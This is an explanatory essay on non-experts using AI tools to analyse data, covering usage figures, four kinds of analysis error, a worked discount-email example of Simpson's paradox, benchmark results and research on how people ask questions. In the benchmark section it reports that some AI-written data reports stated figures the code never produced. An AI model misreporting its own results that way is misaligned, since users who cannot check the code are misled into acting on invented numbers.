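# Whether non-experts can judge data analysis done by AI, and the problem of not knowing what to ask

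## How people without statistical training use AI to analyse data

Data analysis uses records to answer questions. A shop owner might use a year of sales to decide which products to drop, and a hospital might use a table of admissions to find out whether a new procedure shortened stays. Until recently, this took someone who could both choose a statistical method and use the software that carries it out. People without those skills can now attempt it with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write computer code, and since 2023 the companies that sell them have let them run that code on files that users upload.

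An AI analysis tool is a system, built on a language model, that takes data and a request in ordinary words, writes and runs code, and explains the result. Examples include chatbots with this feature, assistants inside spreadsheet programs, and specialised "data science agents". *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) compares 45 of these agents, which all aim to do everything after the user states a goal.

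### One session, step by step

Suppose the manager of a physiotherapy clinic has a spreadsheet of 6,000 appointments. Each row gives the date, the patient's age, whether the clinic sent a text reminder, and whether the patient came. She uploads the file to an AI assistant and asks whether the reminders reduce missed appointments.

The model usually sees only the column names and first few rows of the table, which it gets by writing a few lines of code to open the file and print them. Then it makes a plan (load the data, clean it, compare the two groups, draw a chart) and writes a program to do this, which runs on the company's servers. The first attempt may well fail, perhaps because half the dates are in another format or the attendance column mixes "yes", "Y" and blanks. The model then receives the error message as text, rewrites the program and runs it again. It may repeat this several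 times in a minute. Once the program finishes, the model presents the numbers in a chart and a paragraph. For example, it may conclude that reminders work because patients who got one missed 8% of their appointments, while the others missed 14%.

The repair loop only handles mistakes that produce an error message, so it misses a program that runs smoothly but counts the wrong rows. Newer models often check their output too, and may well catch an implausible result such as an average age of 300. A wrong but plausible figure is much harder to catch, and Rahman and colleagues warn that in long analyses small errors can cascade from one step to the next.

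The manager sees her question, the chart, the paragraph and perhaps a line or two about progress on her screen. The code is often there too, behind a link or in a folded panel, but she cannot read code. Suppose the program dropped 700 rows with no attendance recorded and counted late cancellations as kept appointments. A programmer who opened the panel could find both choices. But the clinic also texts only those patients who gave a mobile number, who may be better organised anyway, and this isn't recorded in the panel or any file. The manager knows it, but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to mention it.

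When people without statistical training use AI to analyse data, the reply is probably more polished than their question. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, estimated the years of schooling a reader would need to understand users' prompts and Claude's replies, and the replies needed about one year more on average. Some of that gap may only reflect how tersely people type. The prose is the part of the result that these users can judge, and it is just as fluent when the figures are wrong.

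### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert user is someone who needs an answer from data but has no training in statistics or programming. The clinic manager is one, but she knows her trade, including how her clinic books patients, which therapist was on leave in March and why Mondays are always bad. The only such information available to the model is what she types or what the file contains.

If she knew statistics, she would know that the two groups of patients may have differed before anyone sent a text, or that a gap between small groups can arise by chance. She could open the panel and find the 700 missing rows if she knew how to program. People can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A software engineer who never studied statistics can follow every line of the code and still be unable to tell whether the comparison is fair. He falls outside the definition, but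 he shares half of the manager's difficulty.

The fact most likely to overturn the result is that only some patients could receive a reminder. She would know this from her work, but seeing that it matters takes some knowledge of statistics.

### How many people do this

The best counts come from the logs of companies that sell AI tools. These companies have an interest in reporting impressive numbers, but their logs record what people did rather than what they remember doing.

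*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations by type of request. The conversations took place on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Data analysis made up 0.4% of the messages, compared with 3% for mathematical calculation and 4.2% for programming. People were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so 0.4% would be about ten million messages a day. The actual number that month may have been lower, because technical requests as a whole fell from 12% of messages to around 5% over the year. ChatGPT's total audience has grown since then, and OpenAI, its maker, now reports more than a billion users.

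The share looks higher at work. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant that goes with Word and Excel, from one week of February 2026. Data analysis, including analysis of Excel files, made up 1.5% of them. The two studies sorted messages by different schemes, so the comparison is rough. The Microsoft figure also excludes use of Copilot directly in a spreadsheet, where a good deal of this work probably happens. Anthropic sorted Claude conversations by what the user had at the end. "Analyses and summaries" accounted for 6% of conversations about work, but that category includes summaries of long documents as well as analyses of tables.

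Shares of messages are also a poor guide to how many people are involved, because one person can send forty messages polishing a report and three about a spreadsheet. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted users as well as messages at 973 organisations, six months after each had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large employers. Of 60 kinds of task, data analysis was among the 12 with the most users in a week. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) uses a cruder measure, which shows how many people have ever used ChatGPT Enterprise's data-analysis tool but not how many use it regularly. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month, 19% had never used the tool, compared with 3% of daily users.

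These logs don't record whether a person has studied statistics. Job titles are the closest substitute, but a poor one because many users have no usable title on file. At the average firm in the 2026 ChatGPT Enterprise study, about 11% of weekly users were engineers or other technical staff, 9% were executives, about 5% each were in finance and marketing, and 4% were in sales.

The Microsoft data get a little closer to the question, because they cross occupation with type of request. "Analytical reasoning", a broader category than data analysis, took up 5% of the prompts from people in research and data analysis. It took up 4% in marketing and 4% in human resources, so on this measure the professionals hardly stand out. They do stand out when it comes to code:

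| Occupational group | Analytical reasoning | Programming assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Research and data analysis | 5% | 16% |
| Human resources and administration | 4% | 5% |
| Marketing and advertising | 4% | 2% |
| Real estate and property management | 3% | 0% |

*Share of each group's prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, February 2026, from Counts and colleagues.*

Perhaps professionals ask for code, which they can inspect, while everyone else asks for the answer. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it, since a request for code may have nothing to do with analysis.

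Official statistics on who uses AI are consistent with this, but less detailed. The US Census Bureau asked firms in 2026 which parts of the business used it. Among firms with AI in at least one business function, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT, according to the trade publication TechInformed. The same research found that nearly 65% of firms whose workers used generative AI in their tasks limited it to one to three types of task. However, managers answered for their staff, and the figures by business function don't show which tasks AI was used for, so they can't establish how many firms give AI their data to analyse.

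During 2026 the work also began to move from chat to agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the number of people at its enterprise customers who use Codex, an agent that first caught on among software engineers, grew 41-fold in sales, 26-fold in marketing and fivefold in engineering between February and the summer. OpenAI does not give the starting numbers, so the larger multiples may reflect growth from a small base. The shift to agents matters more here than its exact size, because an agent leaves the user less to watch. Anthropic found that producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat and office products. In Claude Code, its agent for programming, it typically took a single human instruction. If spreadsheet work changes in the same way, users will lose most of their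 chances to notice something odd.

### What the analyst did besides calculating

Previously, the manager would have taken her question to an analyst, if the clinic had one. Much of the analyst's job came before the calculations. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (Chintakunta, Nascimento and Guimaraes, 2025) describes a standard division of the work into five stages. In the first, which involves no data, the analyst clarifies the objective, the constraints and what would count as success, often by interviewing the people who want the answer. The analyst also decides whether data can answer the question, and which data would.

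At the clinic, an analyst would have talked this through with the manager for perhaps twenty minutes, asking what the manager planned to do with the answer, how the reminders went out and what the blanks in the attendance column meant. The issue with mobile numbers would have come up, quite possibly by accident. The analyst would later have brought back the result and said how much to trust it, already knowing what the manager was about to spend money on.

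Research on AI has mostly passed over this first stage. When Chintakunta and colleagues sorted published studies of language models by the stage they dealt with, 41 covered data analysis and 3 covered defining the problem. Rahman and colleagues also found that most of the 45 systems they examined concentrate on exploring data, drawing charts and building models, and neglect what they call business understanding. Models may still be capable of this work. One of the three studies compared GPT-4, now an old model, with human data scientists on a problem from aluminium production. The humans were better at picking the technical indicators that mattered in that industry, and GPT-4 was better at setting out the task. The choices of the tools' builders may explain the gap in the tools as much as any limit of the models does.

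Human analysts, the older option, cost money, had queues and made mistakes too. Good analysis draws on expertise in business, statistics, programming and presentation, and Rahman and colleagues observe that one person rarely has all of it and many whole teams lack it. For a small clinic, the realistic alternative to an AI tool was a guess or an Excel bar chart, not a careful professional.

### The case for wider access, and the worry

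*Democratizing statistics* (Enríquez, Levine and Nguyen, 2025) is an opinion piece by two researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and a business professor at Berkeley. They imagine a nurse who analyses patient outcomes without waiting for an analyst, a teacher who checks whether a lesson plan worked, and a job-hunter who tests which version of a résumé gets more replies. They expect decisions to come faster and to need less specialised skill. Their most interesting argument is that people outside statistics will ask questions that statisticians would not think to ask, and will find patterns that experts overlooked. If they are right, AI will lead to new analyses as well as making existing ones easier, because people will be able to apply knowledge of their own work directly to the data. The claim is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

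The same three authors, who have taught statistics to beginners, share this worry. They expect that new users will not know to look for missing or impossible values. Levine has seen a dataset with ages above 700. In a group of 100 people whose average age is 40, just three ages entered as 700 would raise the computed average to almost 60. The three also expect new users to accept results that rest on assumptions their data do not meet, and to mistake coincidence for cause, as when a firm credits its social media budget for higher sales when both rise in the busy season. An analysis can go wrong in its code, its method, the question it answers or the conclusions drawn from it, and a beginner has no ready way to notice any of these errors.

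Enríquez and colleagues are still optimistic, because they think a better tool could catch many of these problems itself. It could flag impossible ages, test assumptions before relying on them, log its decisions and request the questionnaire behind a survey. In early 2025 they could already get some of this from ChatGPT by adding two sentences to the request, but a user has to know to add them. If the checks are optional, the novices who need them most "may not recognize" why they matter, so Enríquez and colleagues want developers to switch the checks on by default.

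Such checks can only use information in the file or the conversation. At the clinic, the manager cannot judge the method, nobody has told the model about the mobile numbers, and the analyst who might have connected the two is no longer involved. An unsound answer can therefore go through the whole process without being seen by anyone able to recognise it.

A manager who acts on such an answer is over-relying on AI, which means accepting an output that is wrong, however carefully the user checked it. Someone who checks a result for an hour and still misses the error has over-relied on it, while someone who accepts a correct result without checking it has not, even if she would have accepted a wrong one just as readily. Researchers can therefore measure over-reliance only if they know in advance which answers are wrong, which they can easily arrange in an experiment but seldom in a clinic.

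## How an analysis can be calculated correctly and still mislead

The dropped rows and the overlooked mobile numbers at the clinic are examples of two of the four kinds of error, and each kind takes different knowledge to notice.

### Four kinds of error

An execution error occurs when the code does not do what the plan called for. Suppose the manager wants to compare missed appointments by age, and the ages are in a separate patient file where some patients were registered twice. When the program joins the two tables, it duplicates every appointment for those patients, and 6,000 appointments become 6,400 without an error message. Finding the faulty line takes programming skill, but a manager who knows how busy the clinic was could spot the wrong total if the tool shows it.

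In a method error, the code works as planned but the statistical method does not suit the data. The 6,000 appointments might come from only 900 patients, some of whom miss almost every visit. A standard significance test, which estimates how easily chance alone could produce a result, treats the appointments as 6,000 separate pieces of evidence, so the result looks more certain than it is. A programmer could read every line of the code and see nothing wrong, because noticing the problem takes enough training in statistics to know what the test assumes.

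In a formulation error, the analysis uses a sound method but answers a different question from the one the user needed answered. The manager might ask which therapist has the most missed appointments because she wants to help that person with scheduling. The tool counts them and identifies the therapist who works full time and sees twice as many patients as anyone else. The count is right, but she needed the share of appointments missed. The manager knows what the answer is for, but to notice the error she also has to see that this purpose calls for a different calculation, and she may not.

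An interpretation error occurs when the numbers are right but the conclusion drawn from them is too strong. Suppose the clinic tries a new reminder text on 40 patients, and 4 of them miss their appointment, compared with 6 of 40 who got the old text. The tool writes that the new text cuts missed appointments by a third. But with groups this small, a gap of two or more patients would appear by chance more often than not, even if both texts worked equally well. The manager can read both the sentence and the figures, but she needs a feel for how much small samples vary to notice the problem.

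### The discount email

Suppose the manager of an online shop wants to know whether a discount email raised purchases. She gives an AI tool a file of 2,000 customers. Of the 1,000 who got the email, 420 bought something, compared with 210 of the 1,000 who did not get it.

The tool compares 42% with 21% and checks whether chance could explain the gap. If the email made no difference, both groups would share one purchase rate, and the best estimate of it is 630 out of 2,000, or 31.5%. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, the amount by which such a gap typically strays from zero through chance alone:

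z = (0.42 − 0.21) / √(0.315 × 0.685 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 10

Analysts commonly treat a z-score above about 2 as statistically significant, and a z-score of 10 would practically never occur by chance. So the tool reports that the email doubled purchases, and the manager plans to send more emails.

But the marketing team had sent the email mostly to regular customers, who buy often anyway. Regular customers made up 800 of the people who got it and only 200 of the people who did not.

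| | Got the email | Did not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 400 of 800 bought (50%) | 110 of 200 bought (55%) |
| Occasional customers | 20 of 200 bought (10%) | 100 of 800 bought (12.5%) |
| Everyone | 420 of 1,000 bought (42%) | 210 of 1,000 bought (21%) |

Among regular customers, those who got the email bought slightly less often than those who did not, and the same is true of occasional customers. The overall gap arises because the email went mostly to regular customers. Suppose the email had no effect, and every regular customer bought at the regular average of 51% and every occasional customer at the occasional average of 12%. The group that got the email would still have bought at about 43% and the other group at about 20%. The choice of recipients alone would produce a gap of 23 points, more than the 21 points in the headline.

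For a fairer comparison, the analyst weights both groups to the same mix of customers. Half of the 2,000 are regulars, so each customer type gets equal weight. The adjusted rates are 30% for people who got the email (the average of 50% and 10%) and 33.75% for people who did not (the average of 55% and 12.5%).

These results don't show that the email put people off. The difference among regular customers has a z of about −1.3 and the one among occasional customers about −1.0, so neither is statistically significant. Taken together, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of just under 1. They give no sign that the email worked and are evidence against a large benefit, provided that customer type was the only relevant difference between customers who got the email and those who didn't. It may not have been, because the team might also have picked regulars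 who had not bought for a while. Choosing the recipients at random would have removed this worry.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *De-paradox Tree* (2026), a paper on detecting it, describes the most widely discussed cause, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. In the email example, being a regular customer affects both who gets the email and who buys. The paper warns that people who don't know about the paradox may take the overall figure as strong evidence of causation. They could then shut down a job training programme that works, for example.

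Of the four kinds of error, this is a formulation error. The tool correctly answered whether people who got the email bought more often, but the manager needed to know whether they bought more often than they would have without it. The sentence "the email doubled purchases" adds an interpretation error. Some statisticians would call all of this a method error, because the right method for the manager's real question was one that adjusts for customer type. The label depends on which question you think the tool was answering, and the kinds are hard to separate in other cases too.

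Every sum in the example is right, so rerunning the code or redoing the arithmetic would only confirm the headline. Asking how the team chose the recipients would have exposed the problem. A capable tool may well break the results down by customer type unprompted if the file has a column for it, but otherwise only a person who knows how marketing built its list can raise the question.

### The error of the third kind

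This problem is much older than AI. Statistics students learn about two errors in testing: finding an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Kimball advised scientists on their data at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and most of the paper's cases come from that work.

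In one of them, a researcher wanted to test whether two correlations (measures of how closely two quantities move together) were equal. He phoned a statistician friend, who didn't want a long call and named a standard method, which works for two correlations from separate sets of data. But the researcher had measured three quantities together, and both of his correlations involved the same one, so the method did not apply. The friend learned this only because the researcher thanked him at a seminar they both later attended.

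In another case, an engineer brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes, which were thresholds fixed by his procedure. He had measured the percentage of material above each threshold, but those percentages were not on the list. He explained that his technique could not detect anything smaller than the last size. The statistician mistook the list for a sample of measured particles and gave him a paper on samples with the small values cut off. The engineer came back only because a figure he calculated fell outside the range of a printed table.

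Kimball blames poor communication. Clients may think the statistician won't understand their field, may be unclear about their own ideas, or may know just enough statistics to believe they can state the question themselves. Kimball still holds the statistician responsible for asking, and thinks patient questioning would prevent most of these errors. An AI tool that answers a typed request is in roughly the same position as the friend on the phone, except that no seminar follows.

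Kimball also explained that nobody could say how common the error was, because people hear only about the cases that someone later corrects. For each of those, there must be many that people never hear about. The same problem makes it hard to measure how often AI tools go wrong.

### How often current tools err

Researchers usually measure error rates with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. One of the most recent is *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026). It used public tables of 1,000 rows, on subjects such as house prices and bicycle hire, with a known pattern planted in each so that the right answer was known and a model could not rely on its memory of the original table. Some questions asked what was wrong with the data, such as which label really stood for a missing value. Others asked how the columns affected the outcome, such as which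 column's effect rose to a peak and then fell, and where the peak was. The six models tested could write and run code to answer the questions.

| Model | What is wrong with the data | How columns affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 19% |

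*Share of correct answers by type of question, from Jia and colleagues.*

The models were good at finding faulty data, which is encouraging because Enríquez and colleagues expected beginners to overlook it. They did much worse on the questions that people usually analyse data to answer. Jia and colleagues explain that a model must choose both which columns to examine and which procedure to use, and that different procedures can rank the same columns differently. Many of these failures are therefore probably method errors.

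The researchers also worded each question in two ways, in technical terms and as a business concern. For questions about how columns affect the outcome, the models' accuracy was 51% with the technical wording and 33% with the business wording. Non-experts would normally ask in business terms. The business versions also specified the analysis less exactly, so vagueness as well as vocabulary contributed to the gap. When the models could also consult ready-made summaries and fitted effects for each table, accuracy rose to 71% and 65%, respectively. That suggests the models mostly understood the business questions but struggled to find the right analysis for them.

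Several slightly older benchmarks are more useful for seeing how analyses fail, because their builders sorted the failures by type. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) set 100 open-ended business questions, each with about four tables of data. A language model graded the reports, mostly against criteria written by human experts. GPT-5 scored highest, with about 51 out of 100 in the main results (the paper's text also gives a top score of 56). Across four models, 59% of failures were in execution and calculation, 21% in planning and preparation, and 20% in interpretation. Models did well on questions about what had happened, but their scores dropped sharply on questions about why it had happened or what to do about it.

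*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern. Its 404 questions cover 18 topics in statistics, and for the practical ones a model picks from 35 ready-made statistical functions. GPT-5.1 got 68.6% right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 66.3%. The researchers also examined 38 practical questions that an older model, DeepSeek-V3, had got wrong. In half of them it had chosen the wrong function or none, which is mostly an error of method. In 24% it had run the right calculation but drawn a wrong or unsupported conclusion. The remaining 26% were slips in carrying out the task, and more than half of those only broke the required answer format, which wouldn't matter to an ordinary user. These percentages are rough because they come from only 38 failures, all on questions that a rival model had answered correctly.

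The largest of these failure analyses is in *DSAEval* (2026), which ran 13 models on 641 data science problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 8.2 points out of 10. Two other language models acted as judges, and the researchers counted the faults that the judges mentioned in 8,308 runs that fell short of full marks:

- 52% left part of the task undone.
- 42% had a problem with charts or with interpreting results.
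- 39% misunderstood the data.
- 35% had a fault in method or statistical reasoning.

A run could have several faults, and many of them will be minor, since almost every run fell short of full marks. More seriously, some final reports gave accuracy figures or other results that the code had never produced, which is the extreme form of an interpretation error. Users cannot notice this from the report alone, but they can find it without much statistics by comparing the report with the code's output.

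*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses longer and messier tasks. It has 344, each with about six files, and 102 of them come from the business of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The best combination, the model Kimi-K2.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 48.8%. The largest of the paper's ten categories of failure was data analysis, meaning mistakes in validating data, summarising it or calculating statistics, which could then spread to later steps. Other categories cover runs that hit a time limit or in which the AI could not repair its own code. A user is more likely to notice those failures than a wrong summary, because the tool may return nothing usable.

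These benchmarks disagree on which kind of error is most common, as expected given how much their tasks differ. Zhu and colleagues supplied the functions for the practical questions, so their models had little code to get wrong, while Lei and colleagues' tasks took hundreds of lines. The software that runs a model also affects its score. On Sun and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.7% in one program and 31.6% in another. On Zhu and colleagues' practical questions, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 54% to 85% when the researchers changed the program that ran it. A user of a well-built tool may therefore see far fewer errors than the weaker scores suggest.

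Companies have also replaced most of these models since, so today's error rates are probably lower. The mix of errors may have changed too. Models can find execution errors more easily than other kinds, by running their code and checking the output. If execution errors have declined fastest, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that rerunning the code can't reveal.

### What a benchmark can score

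Execution errors are the easiest to score, because the builder of a benchmark can work out the right number in advance and have a program check the tool's number against it. Method errors are harder to score. According to *Fisher-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to test hypotheses, many benchmarks cover only simple factual queries or predictive models, and few follow an analysis from the choice of a test to the final verdict. There is also often more than one defensible method. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents given different personas often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, yet 86% of their reports passed an AI review of their methods. To allow for this, Lei and colleagues accept an average of about 13 routes to an answer per task.

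Scoring interpretation means judging prose, and most benchmarks now leave that to another language model. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) instead gives an agent noise in place of the real data and tests whether its conclusions change. The agent passed both of the paper's checks on 5 of 11 datasets. On the caschools dataset, it tended to answer yes to the research question, but its answers on noise were too similar for that yes to mean much. A user who saw only the confident answer could not have known this.

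Benchmarks mostly miss formulation errors, because an answer can only be marked right or wrong if the question is already settled. To make scoring fair, *DSAEval* had two experts reject candidate questions that were vague, underspecified or dependent on information the agent could not get. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark does not cover finding out what the user requires. The instructions for an example task from Sun and colleagues even state how to treat missing values. The "planning" failures that Lei and colleagues report come closest to formulation errors, but they concern how a model breaks down a question already set. A tool could get full marks on such tests and still tell the shop manager that her email doubled purchases, because the question "did people who got the email buy more often?" has a valid reference answer.

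Some recent benchmarks try to address this gap. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) points out that a database query can run without errors and still return the wrong business number, for example because the company has two valid definitions of a term. In about half of Lee's 400 tasks, the right response is to ask for clarification, abstain or refuse. *CausalGame* (2026) tests for the kind of mistake the shop manager made. An agent sees data only on drones that survived, or lacks a variable that affects both cause and outcome, and must work out what else to observe. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examines whether models choose the right outcome to predict. Researchers can therefore score formulation errors, but only those they thought to include, and only where the agent has some way to find the missing fact.

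Jia and colleagues mention a set of hospital records in which pneumonia patients who also had asthma died less often than the others, probably because doctors sent them to intensive care earlier and treated them more aggressively. Someone who took the figure at face value might conclude that asthma protects people with pneumonia and that these patients need less care. The researchers planted a similar pattern in their own tables, a category with an unusually high or low average outcome, and a model gets the point for finding it. A model that found the pattern in the hospital records would have calculated correctly, but someone who knew how the doctors treated those patients would still have had to explain it.

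## Why people who know little about a subject ask few questions about it

The shop manager in the discount email example could have quickly asked the marketing team how it chose the recipients, and she would have understood the answer. But she would first have had to suspect that the choice mattered, and people mostly learn to suspect this from training in statistics or from having been misled before.

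*From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026), a paper on data tools for companies, calls a version of this the blank-query-box problem. An analyst connects an assistant to a database of eighty unfamiliar tables. The assistant may translate English into database queries perfectly, but that doesn't help until the analyst knows which questions are worth asking. If trained analysts struggle with this in a new database, a clinic or shop manager probably does more often.

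### Meno's puzzle

Plato described the general form of this problem about 2,400 years ago in his dialogue *Meno*. After he and Socrates fail to define virtue, Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing at all what it is, or recognise it on finding it. Socrates restates this as the argument that people cannot search for what they know, because they already have it, or for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for (Haslanger, *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, MIT teaching handout).

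The usual reply is that there is a middle ground between knowing and not knowing. *Inquiry in the Meno* (2022), a chapter in a companion to Plato, argues that the puzzle as Socrates understands it is logically valid but has a false premise. People can inquire into something they don't know by starting from true beliefs that fall short of knowledge. Socrates illustrates this by asking a slave who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The slave first suggests doubling the sides, sees that this gives four times the area, and eventually finds the right answer.

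The slave in Plato's Meno had enough true beliefs about squares to make progress, but Socrates chose the questions. The clinic manager also has the true belief she needs about the mobile numbers, but nobody is there to ask her about it.

### The text-editor experiment

Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, tried to measure how much people have to know about a subject before they ask questions about it. They had noticed that beginners asked very little at a seminar on computer techniques meant for them, while expert programmers dominated the discussion. (Norman (2015), in *In memory of Naomi Miyake*, credits Miyake with both the idea and the work.) They predicted that the number of questions would follow an inverted U. People would ask few questions about material far beyond them, because they have no framework to fit a question into, more about material that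 was new but within reach, and few about material they had already mastered.

Sixty psychology undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors took part. People at the time operated text editors by typing commands, and half of the students first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of one editor. All sixty then studied a second editor, NED, from one of two manuals, which made four groups of 15. The easy manual used plain words, taught five commands and gave concrete examples before abstract explanations. The hard manual was written for experienced readers, taught seven commands and three special characters, and gave the abstract explanations first.

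Each manual consisted of 30 cards with a sentence or two on each. The students read them in order and said every thought and question aloud. The experimenter recorded the questions but never answered them, so that no student got more information than another. Miyake and Norman then counted how many concepts each student asked about. They included questions such as "Is NED a person?" but left out repeated questions, rephrasings and questions with no real content.

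| Group | Concepts asked about | Adjusted for talkativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Easy manual, novices | 15.1 | 2.1 |
| Easy manual, trained learners | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Hard manual, novices | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Hard manual, trained learners | 15.3 | 1.8 |

*Average per student, from Miyake and Norman.*

The last column corrects for the fact that some people simply talk more. Before the main task, every student read a deliberately obscure explanation of Owari, an African board game. Miyake and Norman replaced the 12 students who recognised it, so everyone left was a novice at the game, and differences in how much they asked should reflect how talkative they were. Across all the students, the two tasks were related roughly like this:

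questions about the editor = 6.2 + 1.7 × questions about the game

They therefore divided each student's count by 1.7 times the number of questions that student had asked about Owari. A student who asked 5 questions about Owari and then asked about 17 concepts in the manual would score 17 / (1.7 × 5) = 2.

Training led people to ask fewer questions about the easy manual and more about the hard one. This interaction between training and difficulty was significant at the 1% level with the adjustment (F = 32.4) and without it (F = 11.7).

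The comparison on the hard manual is weaker than the interaction suggests. Individual counts had a standard deviation of 7.6 in both groups, so the standard error of the difference between 12.5 and 15.3 is about 2.8. That is as large as the difference itself, which could easily be due to chance. The difference becomes significant only after the adjustment, which matters here because the novices who got the hard manual happened to be the most talkative group. They had asked an average of 7.2 questions about the board game, compared with 5.5 for the trained learners who got the same manual. The adjustment is reasonable, but the claim that novices ask fewer questions than trained people about hard material depends on it.

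Even the novices with the hard manual asked about 12.5 concepts in 30 cards. They also turned back to earlier cards about twice as often as novices with the easy manual. Miyake and Norman take this as a sign that the novices were trying to follow and "simply did not know what they should ask". All the students had also been told to voice every question, an instruction that users of an AI tool don't get. The experiment had only two levels of training and two manuals, so its four results fit an inverted U but are too few to show the shape of the curve.

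### Later studies: fewer good questions

Later research has mostly not supported the inverted-U prediction. Van der Meij (1994) reviewed the research in *Student Questioning* and reported that nine out of ten studies found a straight-line relationship, in which people asked more questions the less they knew. Van der Meij thought it unfortunate that researchers still cited the inverted U so widely.

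The claim that people who know little about a subject ask few questions about it is probably wrong in most settings. The two findings may be compatible, because Miyake and Norman's novices also asked far more questions than trained learners when the manual was easy. Perhaps most later studies used material their participants could understand, and people ask fewer questions only when the material is much too hard for them.

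Knowledge has a more consistent effect on the kind of questions people ask. *Question asking* (van der Meij, 1990) reports an experiment in which fifth-graders had to work out the meanings of words and could ask a specific question, a global one or none. When they had to make up their own questions, pupils who knew little to begin with asked fewer specific questions and more global ones. Van der Meij's review also describes an experiment in which people could ask whatever they liked before making a chocolate mousse. Those who knew more about cooking asked more about how the task was organised and what the finished result should be. Graesser and Person (1994) found something similar in tutoring sessions. Students' achievement was unrelated to how many questions they asked, but once they had some experience of tutoring, those who asked better questions also achieved more.

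*Question Asking During Procedural Learning* (Robertson and Swartz, 1987) is the study closest to data analysis. Six students learned a spreadsheet program by entering four sets of data while thinking aloud, and asked 166 questions between them. At first they mostly asked about something that had just happened, such as "Where did that go?" and "What did I do wrong?" By the fourth set, they more often asked about something that might happen, such as whether pressing a key would remove an entry. Robertson and Swartz attribute this to beginners lacking the knowledge to make predictions. Six students is a very small sample, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests which errors a non-expert user will ask about. When a total comes out at 6,400 appointments instead of 6,000, the manager has something to react to. When the tool reports that an email doubled purchases, nothing looks odd,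 so she would have to think of a possible problem herself and ask whether the choice of recipients could have produced the gap.

AI tools do remove one obstacle to asking questions, which is having to ask another person. Van der Meij's review divides asking a question into three steps: becoming puzzled, putting the puzzle into words and saying it to someone. Many questions are lost at the last step, because pupils fear looking stupid or don't want to take up the teacher's time. Graesser and Person found that students asked questions about 240 times as often in tutoring as in classrooms. A chatbot is at least as private as a tutor and never gets impatient, so people may well ask it things they would not ask a colleague. This helps people who are already puzzled, but not the shop manager, who isn't puzzled because she has just read that her email worked.

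### Asking for something you can't describe

*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) argues that people turn to a search system because they recognise an anomaly in what they know, meaning a gap or inconsistency that stops them from solving a problem. They generally can't specify what would resolve it, because that is the knowledge they lack.

Most search systems of the time were built on the assumption that people could specify what they needed to know. These systems returned the document that most closely matched a request, treating the request as a rough version of the ideal document. But the person making a request lacks some of the knowledge that the document's author has, so there is little reason to expect the request to resemble the document. Belkin and his co-authors proposed asking people to describe their problem instead, and having the system work out what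 was missing. They interviewed 35 users and mapped how the ideas in each person's description connected. In their judgement, ordinary matching suited only two of the 35. They relied on what seemed "intuitively appropriate", so the figure is better evidence of how common vague needs are than of how well their alternative worked.

Their account starts with a person who has noticed an anomaly. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, goes back a step further, to needs that a person may not be aware of. Taylor describes four levels of need, which the shop manager's case can illustrate:

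1. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably can't put into words. The manager feels uneasy about what the shop spends on promotions.
2. The conscious need is a rambling description of the problem. She wonders whether the promotions do any good, and whether regular customers would buy anyway.
3. The formalised need is a clear statement. Did the discount email raise purchases?
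4. The compromised need is the question recast to suit the system that will answer it. Compare purchases by customers who did and did not get the email.

An AI tool usually receives the fourth version. In this case the most useful clue, the thought about regular customers, was in the second.

Taylor interviewed librarians in specialist libraries about how they work back from the compromised question to an earlier one. They try to establish the subject, the purpose, the person's background, how the request fits the way the library organises its files, and what sort of answer the person will accept. Taylor thought the purpose was probably the most important, because people who cannot define what they want can often still explain why they want it. One visitor who asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* was working on a company proposal about commercial aviation. Another wanted to check whether a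 certain place existed, and the request became a search on rat repellents. One librarian recommended being "eternally suspicious" of the first request. Another said getting the question in writing didn't help, because writing gives no feedback.

These are experienced people's accounts of their own work, and Taylor acknowledged that nobody had quantitative data on the process. But they agree closely with the advice Kimball gave statisticians a decade earlier. The method also depends on someone asking the questioner questions in return, which AI tools may or may not do.

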